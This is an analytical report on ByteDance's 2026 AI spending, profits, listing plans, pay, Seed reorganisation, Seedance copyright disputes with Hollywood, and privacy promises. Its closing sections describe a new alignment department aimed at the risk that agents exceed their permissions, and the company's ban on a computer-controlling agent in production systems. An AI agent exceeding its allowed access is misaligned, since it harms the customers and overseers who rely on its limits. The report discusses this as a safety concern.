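AI spending will affect profit more in later years. The next table assumes that ByteDance buys equipment evenly through each year and writes it off over five years. The figures for 2026 and 2027 are the upper limits of plans the company has discussed.

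| Year | Capital spending | Depreciation on purchases since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $11 billion | $1 billion |
| 2025 | $21 billion | $4 billion |
| 2026 | Up to $70 billion | $13 billion |
| 2027 | Up to $100 billion | $30 billion |

The estimate is somewhat high, because buildings last longer than chips. Still, if ByteDance carries out both plans in full, depreciation could rise by about $17 billion in 2027 alone, more than 40% of the profit ByteDance is on course to make in 2026. The company could cover the increase if its revenue keeps growing by 30% a year, but it would have to pay for the chips even if growth stopped.

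A good profit figure might not mean that AI has started to make money. For example, ByteDance's $6 billion sale of Moonton, which it bought for about $4 billion in 2021, could add a one-off gain to reported profit.

### Why ByteDance can accept lower profit

ByteDance is private, so it can spend this heavily without explaining its margin to the public every few months, and it has no listed share price that might fall. The Bamboo Works' *TikTok is ByteDance's global operation* points out that private status spares the company much of the burden of disclosure. Zhang's super-voting shares also let him outvote investors who would prefer higher profits now.

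Investors have other ways to get their money back. In December 2023, ByteDance offered to buy up to $5 billion of their shares at a price similar to the $160 a share it was offering employees. Investors can also sell to one another, as the Bank of China company did.

A listing looked more likely after TikTok settled its American dispute in January 2026, and Ramaswamy and Yang thought it might happen within a couple of years. But in early May the board decided not to list for now, according to unnamed people cited in an automatically generated DoNews brief. ChainCatcher's *ByteDance postpones IPO plans, with off-market gray market valuation approaching $1 trillion* (2026), which relays foreign media, gives the same date. Both sources are weak, but Augment, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Liang told staff a listing was "not on the table at this time".

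ChainCatcher attributes the decision to Zhang's reported belief that ByteDance's valuation could still grow and that listing now would give too much of the benefit to late investors who had taken no risk. "No risk" is an exaggeration, since anyone who bought shares at a $600 billion valuation could lose a lot of money. But the rest of the argument makes sense if he is right about growth.

If ByteDance sold a 5% stake at a valuation of $600 billion, it would raise $30 billion. If the company were later worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, and the existing owners would have given up a gain of $20 billion. Borrowing the $30 billion instead might cost a little over $1 billion a year in interest. But if the investment in AI did poorly, selling shares would be the better choice, because the new shareholders would bear part of the loss, whereas a loan would still have to be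 repaid in full.

Staying private also has disadvantages. ByteDance spends cash buying back shares that investors in a listed company could sell on the stock market, which leaves less cash for chips. Its secrecy makes episodes like the one in April more likely. A listed company would have published its reported and adjusted profit side by side, so readers could have quickly seen what caused the fall.

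Semafor's *ByteDance profit falls on AI spending* (2026) treated the fall as a sign of the financial difficulties facing China's technology companies, which it said had put attracting users ahead of making money. It cited the expensive gifts AI companies offered over the Lunar New Year. This criticism fits the free Doubao app better than ByteDance as a whole, which earned tens of billions of dollars in 2025 by every estimate except the disputed one. Semafor did not mention Li's reply.

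The analysts Yang cites were more sympathetic, seeing ByteDance as part of a general trend among China's leading internet companies of accepting weaker near-term returns to compete with foreign rivals. Yang adds that the big American technology companies each spent more than $70 billion on AI in 2025. ByteDance's spending is therefore not unusual, though the whole industry could be spending too much.

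虎嗅网 makes a better case for the company's resilience. ByteDance's apps take up 40% of the time people in China spend on the 50 most popular apps, compared with 29% for Tencent's. In the first half of 2026, ByteDance's profit nearly equalled the $22.1 billion that Tencent and Alibaba earned together, and their revenues were growing by only about 10%. By those figures, Tencent's margin was 28% and Alibaba's was 7%. ByteDance's 16.7% is therefore low for a company that relies mainly on advertising, but not alarming for one that also runs shops.

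The critics' best evidence is how little money AI brings in. At July's rate, ByteDance's model business would earn about $2 billion in half a year, but profit was $6 billion to $9 billion lower than it would have been at the old margin. Even if AI caused only half of that shortfall, ByteDance would be several billion dollars worse off for the half-year after counting everything its models earned. The company can afford this for years at its present income, but depreciation on its 2026 purchases has barely begun.

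## Staff, organisation and public trust

At the January staff meeting, Liang named several things besides computation that ByteDance would need to reach the peak. According to Sun, they included more able staff, better pay, strategic focus, businesses that work closely together and "world-class public trust". By December the company had raised pay, sold a game studio and reorganised many of its engineers. It had also made promises about copyright, privacy and AI safety, which outsiders can check only in part.

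### Pay and departures

ByteDance announced the pay changes in an email to its staff worldwide in December 2025, a month before the speech. The bonus pool for the 2025 review, which includes performance-based stock options, was 35% larger than the pool for the previous review. The budget for raises was "up 1.5 times", in Sun's wording, which could mean that it grew by half or to two and a half times its old size. ByteDance also raised the top and bottom of the pay range for every job level.

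Liang wanted pay to stay ahead of the leading employers in every market. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because ByteDance does not publish its pay ranges. The bonus pool grew by 35%, only slightly faster than revenue, which grew 29% in 2025 by The Information's figures. The pool also had to cover any growth in staff. If the workforce grew by 10%, the average bonus rose by about 23%.

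For researchers who own shares, ByteDance's valuation may matter more. Shares worth $100 at the August 2025 buyback valuation would have been worth about $190 a year later, by CapLight's estimate.

More than 70 people left Seed in the year or so to April 2026, and 30 of them took AI infrastructure jobs at Tencent, according to DoNews. Seed had about 1,000 researchers and engineers in December, according to 中财网's *字节跳动AI高层大改组 梁汝波掌舵加速追赶OpenAI* (2026), so it lost roughly 7% of its staff in a year. That is not a high rate for a technology company, but losing 30 infrastructure engineers to one competitor could do disproportionate harm, because these engineers keep the chips busy. Most of those who left probably did so before the raises could have affected their decision, so the figure is a poor test of whether the raises worked.

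Other employees left to start companies. By April, more than 30 AI companies with ties to ByteDance had raised money. Yang Jianchao, who once led ByteDance's work on models that combine text, images and video, founded a video-generation company in 2025 and planned to raise $50 million.

Huang Wenhao, who led the evaluation of Seed's models, left around October 2026 and may also start a company, according to 钛媒体. He had earlier co-founded the start-up 01.AI, where he led the training of a large model. The article suggests that the narrow division of labour in a big laboratory drives out people who want to build a whole model themselves. This is a guess about Huang's motives, but ByteDance does have this problem, because it spent much of 2026 dividing its researchers' work more finely, and a larger bonus does little for a researcher who wants to run everything.

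### Fewer unrelated businesses

ByteDance's largest sale of 2026 was the game studio Moonton, which Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group bought in March. Moonton's managers stayed in their jobs. DoNews reports that ByteDance stopped work on AI glasses in February because it could not make them different enough from other companies' products. Both decisions fit the principles Liang explained in August, which were to concentrate on a few closely related things and do what ByteDance can do better than others.

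In his December letter, Liang wrote that the company had shrunk some businesses that differed from its main ones, split off others and turned others into subsidiaries. He did not name them. When he took over as chief executive in November 2021, he divided ByteDance into six business units, according to 钛媒体.

| Business unit in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Douyin | Keeps its product team but shares engineers and algorithms with other apps |
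| TikTok | Same as Douyin |
| Feishu | Product team merged with Doubao's, sales team with Volcano Engine's |
| Volcano Engine | Part of the Creativity Service Platform, with its model-service engineers moved to Seed |
| Dali Education | ByteDance has gradually withdrawn from education |
| Nuverse (games) | ByteDance has gradually withdrawn from games |

ByteDance now has fewer unrelated businesses, but it is working on more kinds of AI. Seed's robotics team was hiring a technical leader around the beginning of June. The chip unit is developing four types of processor, including ones for video and for moving data. Liang can reasonably call all of this AI, but robots and processors need different specialists, factories and customers. So far, he has applied his principle of concentrating on the trunk much more effectively to removing games than to choosing between AI projects.

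### Reorganising from July to November

ByteDance began its reorganisation in July by splitting Feishu. Zhao Qi, the head of Doubao, took over Feishu's product team. Feishu's sales staff joined Volcano Engine's sales staff in the new Creativity Service Platform under Tan Dai. The engineers connecting Doubao to a company's documents now had the same boss as the engineers building the document software, and customers could buy both from one sales team.

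In August Seed reorganised its foundation-model team into four departments, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). Seed had previously divided much of this work by type of material, such as text, code, images and speech. The new departments followed the stages of building a model:

- **Pretrain Data**, under Li Chenggang, prepares all the material for the first stage of training.
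- **Horizon RL**, under Tang Shengyu, uses reinforcement learning to raise the model's general ability.
- **Product Posttrain-Work**, under Qin Yujia, adapts models for office tasks and agents.
- **Product Posttrain-Chat**, under Zhu Wenjia, adapts them for conversation with consumers.

This arrangement suits a model that handles several kinds of material at once, because if the text and image teams each choose their own training data, neither is responsible for whether the mixture works. The division between work and chat fits less well with Liang's argument in January that consumers and businesses together make a model well-rounded. Each team will now learn from the other's users only if someone passes the lessons on, perhaps through the data or reinforcement-learning department.

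ByteDance also formed a separate top-level department for AI data and safety that month, according to TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Despite the department's name, TechNode lists only data work: finding, generating and cleaning data, and judging its quality. Much of this work seems to duplicate Pretrain Data's, even after a year of consolidation.

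In November the engineers behind Volcano Ark, the platform through which customers rent ByteDance's models, moved into Seed. The remaining Ark staff became Seed MaaS, and Wu Di ran both groups. The move has a clear technical purpose, because a model's design largely determines how much each answer costs, and the engineers who serve customers know where the money goes. If they see that agents keep rereading the same files, for example, Seed can design the next model to store that work more cheaply. 钛媒体 adds that customers' complaints could reach the researchers sooner.

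### The December letter

Liang's letter of 8 December extended the same approach to the whole company. In its title, he promised to strengthen the organisation of product and technology by function, trade computation for intelligence more efficiently, and climb the peak.

According to the text in 虎嗅网's *字节回归创始人模式，梁汝波亲自挂帅Seed Model，核心业务收归职能化统筹* (2026), Liang Rubo began by saying that ByteDance had let product and technology drive innovation in its early years. It had also organised its core business by function instead of by business unit. Staff called this "develop a company as a product". He said the company later made compromises while expanding and dealing with "other complex challenges". He did not mention that he had created the six business units.

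The central argument of the letter has three steps:

1. The feeds, Doubao, the video-making app Jimeng and the model service all use larger and more efficient computation to obtain stronger intelligence.
2. They therefore need the same systems. At the bottom are computing technology and the software that assigns work to chips. Above that come models, data, training and inference, and at the top are shared components such as accounts, payments and data platforms.
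3. Specialist teams should build these systems once for everyone. This develops expertise and lowers the cost of each additional use.

In a company organised into business units, an engineer who improves Douyin's ranking model works for the head of Douyin, who also controls the app's design and budget. In a functional organisation, she works for the head of algorithms, alongside people who do the same job for TikTok and Toutiao. She can share improvements with them more easily, but her boss is not responsible for Douyin as a whole.

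Liang allowed some exceptions. He encouraged staff to move between jobs, kept a few small teams to explore new ideas, and wrote that operations and compliance in each market should remain local.

The appointments in 凤凰网's version of the letter apply the principle. Zhi Ying heads a new product strategy department for the information platforms. Liu Zuotao runs the platforms' algorithms, and Liang Yuming runs their engineering. The product teams of Douyin and TikTok still report to their existing bosses, Zhang Lidong and Shou Chew, and have a secondary reporting line to Zhi.

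Liang Rubo became head of Seed's model department, where nine managers now report to him. They include Wu Yonghui, who had led Seed, and the heads of the four departments created in August, who had reported to Wu. Tan Dai, whose Creativity Service Platform sells the models, also reports directly to Liang.

### The case for central control

Scarce chips are a good reason to centralise. Suppose an office assistant needs 60,000 chips during the working day and 10,000 in the evening, while a video app needs 40,000 during the day and 70,000 in the evening. Together they need 130,000 chips if each business keeps enough for its own busiest hours, but only 100,000, or 23% fewer, if they share. The saving depends on having chips that suit both kinds of work and a manager with the authority to move them. ByteDance may already have been sharing many of its chips, in which case it would gain less from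 centralising.

ByteDance can share researchers between teams. Engineers who learn to use chips efficiently for Douyin's ranking model can apply some of the same methods to Doubao. With the chief executive in charge of Seed, the team is less likely to lose a dispute over chips or data to a business that earns more money. 钛媒体 attributes his taking over directly to ByteDance's lag in language models.

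The results of reorganisation are uncertain. Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in 2023, and its models later became some of the world's best. Microsoft reorganised itself by function in 2013 but still failed in mobile phones.

Liang's examples were Apple and the chipmaker TSMC, both successful companies organised by function. But Apple sells a small range of closely related products and TSMC makes chips for other companies, while ByteDance has to run video apps, shops, office software and a cloud business.

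ByteDance could also share technology under the old structure. Before the letter, it had already put LONGER, its system for processing long viewing histories, into dozens of services. The letter contains no example of a project that failed because the business units were separate, and no estimate of how much computing the change will save.

A functional structure also sends disagreements to more senior managers. A new Douyin feature may need designers, engineers and algorithm specialists, who now have different bosses. The first manager with authority over all of them is Liang. Under the letter alone, he has at least 13 direct reports, nine of them in Seed, on top of his duties as chief executive. He trained as an engineer and once ran ByteDance's human resources, but he is not known for AI research, so the researchers who report to him may get faster decisions about chips and hiring than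 about science.

His two jobs also conflict. As chief executive, he divides chips between Seed and the other businesses, and as head of Seed he is now one of the people asking for them. If Seed keeps missing its goals, he will have to judge his own work, unless Zhang Yiming or the board does.

Frequent changes also have drawbacks. ByteDance set up Seed's four new departments in August, and by December their heads had a different boss. Zhu Wenjia reported to Liang until ByteDance placed him under Wu in October 2025, and 14 months later he reports to Liang again. Some of these changes happened while Seed was reportedly training its largest model so far.

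Reorganisation may also fail to address the main problem. According to 每经网, Zhang told AI staff in November that a shortage of data was the most important bottleneck, and that Seed's pre-training datasets were clearly smaller than those of leading foreign laboratories. A single data department might collect and clean material faster, but moving TikTok's engineers into a shared team will do little for a language model that needs more good text and code.

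### Who lost power?

Chinese commentators read the letter mainly for who had gained or lost power. One, Mr.25, whose commentary 虎嗅网 republished, concluded that three executives had lost power and three had gained it. The letter lists their new jobs but doesn't give reasons for the changes.

| Executive | New position in the letter | Mr.25's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Wu Yonghui | One of nine Seed managers under Liang | Demoted, probably because Seed did badly |
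| Han Shangyou | Develops new AI businesses and reports to Shi Guang | Lost control of Douyin's mature businesses |
| Zhang Nan | Management adviser who reports to Liang | Out of frontline management |
| Zhi Ying | Heads product strategy for the information platforms | Gained the most |
| Shi Guang | Reports to Liang and oversees Han | Expanded from research into new businesses |
| Liu Zuotao | Heads algorithms for the information platforms | Rose from Douyin to the whole group |

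Wu has clearly lost authority, since people who used to report to him now report to Liang. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Wu led all of Seed for little more than a year, and some of the decisions that left it behind in coding may have been made before he took over or by his superiors.

Han's move is more ambiguous. He gave up a very large business for one that barely exists, which most executives would regard as a demotion. But Liang has told staff that AI is the most important thing ByteDance does, and he may have wanted an experienced manager to build the next product. The size of Han's new budget would be better evidence of whether he was demoted than his title.

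### Hollywood's complaints about Seedance

ByteDance's video models have most visibly strained its promise of public trust. It launched Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026 through Doubao and its Dreamina platform, according to Screen Daily. A realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which a film-maker made with a two-line prompt, spread widely. Within a day, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major Hollywood studios, accused ByteDance of using copyrighted American works "on a massive scale". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected to the use of its members' voices and faces, according to an AFP report carried by LexisNexis.

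Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony Pictures sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop. ByteDance replied that it respected intellectual property and was adding safeguards. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The association wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance a week to list the steps it had taken.

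In mid-March DoNews reported that ByteDance had paused the global launch of Seedance 2.0. By 27 March ByteDance was releasing the model in many countries through CapCut, with a ban on generating copyrighted material. The videos carried credentials based on C2PA, a technical standard for recording how a file was made.

On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA signed a memorandum of understanding on copyright safeguards for Seedance and the image model Seedream, according to Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026). Engadget's *ByteDance agrees to reel in its AI models to protect Hollywood IPs* (2026) reports that the agreement covers ByteDance's AI models on TikTok, CapCut and Dreamina, and those used by TikTok's American joint venture. Charles Rivkin, the MPA's chief executive, praised ByteDance's "meaningful guardrails", according to PetaPixel's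 *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026).

Rivkin's praise is good evidence of progress, because six months earlier he had accused ByteDance of disregarding copyright law, and studios were still suing another AI company, Midjourney. Anyone with an account can also test the safeguards by asking Seedance for a famous cartoon character. How often the safeguards fail is much harder to find out, since ByteDance and the MPA published no failure rate with the agreement. If people made a million forbidden requests a day and the software caught 99% of them, 10,000 would still get through.

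The agreement is also designed to protect the MPA's members. An independent illustrator has no comparable organisation to negotiate for her. ByteDance faced a similar problem in China in April. Its short-drama app Hongguo removed an AI-generated series because the producer could not prove it had permission to use people's likenesses, and suspended the producer's uploads for 15 days.

Safeguards on a model's output do not settle whether ByteDance had the right to train on the material. Warner Bros. raised this issue in its letter, calling the use of its work "a deliberate design choice", according to ArcaMax. Outsiders cannot settle the question by testing prompts, because safeguards can block images of a character that appeared thousands of times in the training data.

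In early October the American judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that ByteDance must face a lawsuit over claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train models such as MagicVideo, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The ruling could force ByteDance to disclose some of its training data to the plaintiffs, though it does not mean that the company broke the law. Liang wants far more data for the next models, so a defeat could affect his plan as well as ByteDance's reputation.

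### Privacy promises

In January Liang promised high standards in protecting the interests of users and customers, especially their data and privacy. He also said the company would take the concerns of the public and regulators seriously. Sun's account includes no targets, deadlines or outside audit for these commitments.

Ye Jianye, appointed in the December letter, is responsible for security, privacy and compliance on the information and transaction platforms outside China, and reports to Shou Chew, TikTok's chief executive. The published appointments include nobody with the same job for the AI products.

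In the letter, Liang also calls for shared accounts, payments and data platforms. Suppose a woman asks Doubao about a lump in her breast and then opens Douyin. With a common data platform, ByteDance could in principle use her question to choose her videos or advertisements. Liang did not write that ByteDance would do this, and software can keep such records separate. But users depend more on rules they cannot see as the products share more systems.

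Sharing engineers creates a similar difficulty abroad. Foreign governments have questioned for years how independent TikTok is from its Chinese parent. One executive who reports to Liang now oversees algorithms for both TikTok and Douyin, and the letter does not explain how the American joint venture fits in.

Regulators can check privacy claims that users have no way to verify. In May 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million over transfers of European users' data to China. TikTok had told the commission during the inquiry that it did not store this data in China, but later disclosed that it had found some there. TikTok said it would appeal. Whatever the outcome, the case is a reason to give little weight to a privacy promise that nobody outside the company has tested.

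ByteDance has been less open about another complaint. In February people claimed that Doubao's phone assistant, which can operate apps on a user's behalf, had security holes. According to DoNews, the assistant's team called this a smear by competitors and said it had not received a proper report of any flaw, but also said it had strengthened its protections. Both statements could be true, but an independent security test would have been more convincing than either.

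### A department for AI safety

In October 2026 Seed created a department called Alignment & Preparedness. Alignment means making a model act as people intend and within the limits they set. The Paper, a Chinese news outlet, obtained an internal email about the department and reported that Seed was the first leading AI laboratory in China to set up a separate one for this work. Most others treat alignment as part of general compliance, according to DoNews.

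Yan Lin leads the department and originally reported to Wu Yonghui. Seed's Responsible AI team and some staff who worked on chat models joined him. They are to write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test for dangers and monitor models in use. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026), the department concentrates on the risks that agents might exceed their permissions and that advanced models might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

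ByteDance already had some experience of the first risk internally. In March it barred staff from installing OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a computer, on its core production systems. It listed five risks and recommended an in-house tool instead. By the autumn ByteDance was selling agents to other companies, whose systems would face similar risks.

Seed gave a commercial reason for the new department. Its recruitment post described safety as a core capability that will decide whether companies can use models on a large scale, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). This is a good argument for preventing failures that customers notice, such as an agent deleting a client's files. It is a weaker argument for preventing models from helping people make weapons, because the victims of an attack would probably not be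 ByteDance's customers, and few companies would pay extra for a model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen. Reducing the weapons risk requires managers who will spend money or delay a release without expecting more sales.

Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, about 1% of its total staff. The department also includes transferred employees, but Seed has not disclosed how many. Seed promised the department computing capacity "comparable" to that of the teams building its leading models. This is a very large commitment if it means the same total, but a small department would get only a small share if it means the same amount per researcher. ByteDance could clarify this by publishing how many chip-hours the department uses.

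Yan's position after December is also unclear. The heads of Seed's four other departments now report directly to Liang, but Yan is not among the nine managers on the published list. If he still reports to Wu, safety is the only one of the five departments whose head does not report directly to the chief executive. A safety team most needs direct access to the chief executive when it wants to delay a model the rest of the company is eager to release.

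Seed says it will seek independent testing and work with universities and research institutes. The October reports name no tester, date or required test, and include no results. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents with the safety results for their main models. The companies choose what to include, but readers can at least compare one model with the next and ask why a result got worse.

Outsiders can do some safety testing without Seed's help. They can download its open models, such as Seed-OSS, or rent the Doubao models from Volcano Engine and try to make them misbehave. But they cannot test a model before its release, see the results of Seed's own tests, or know whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch.
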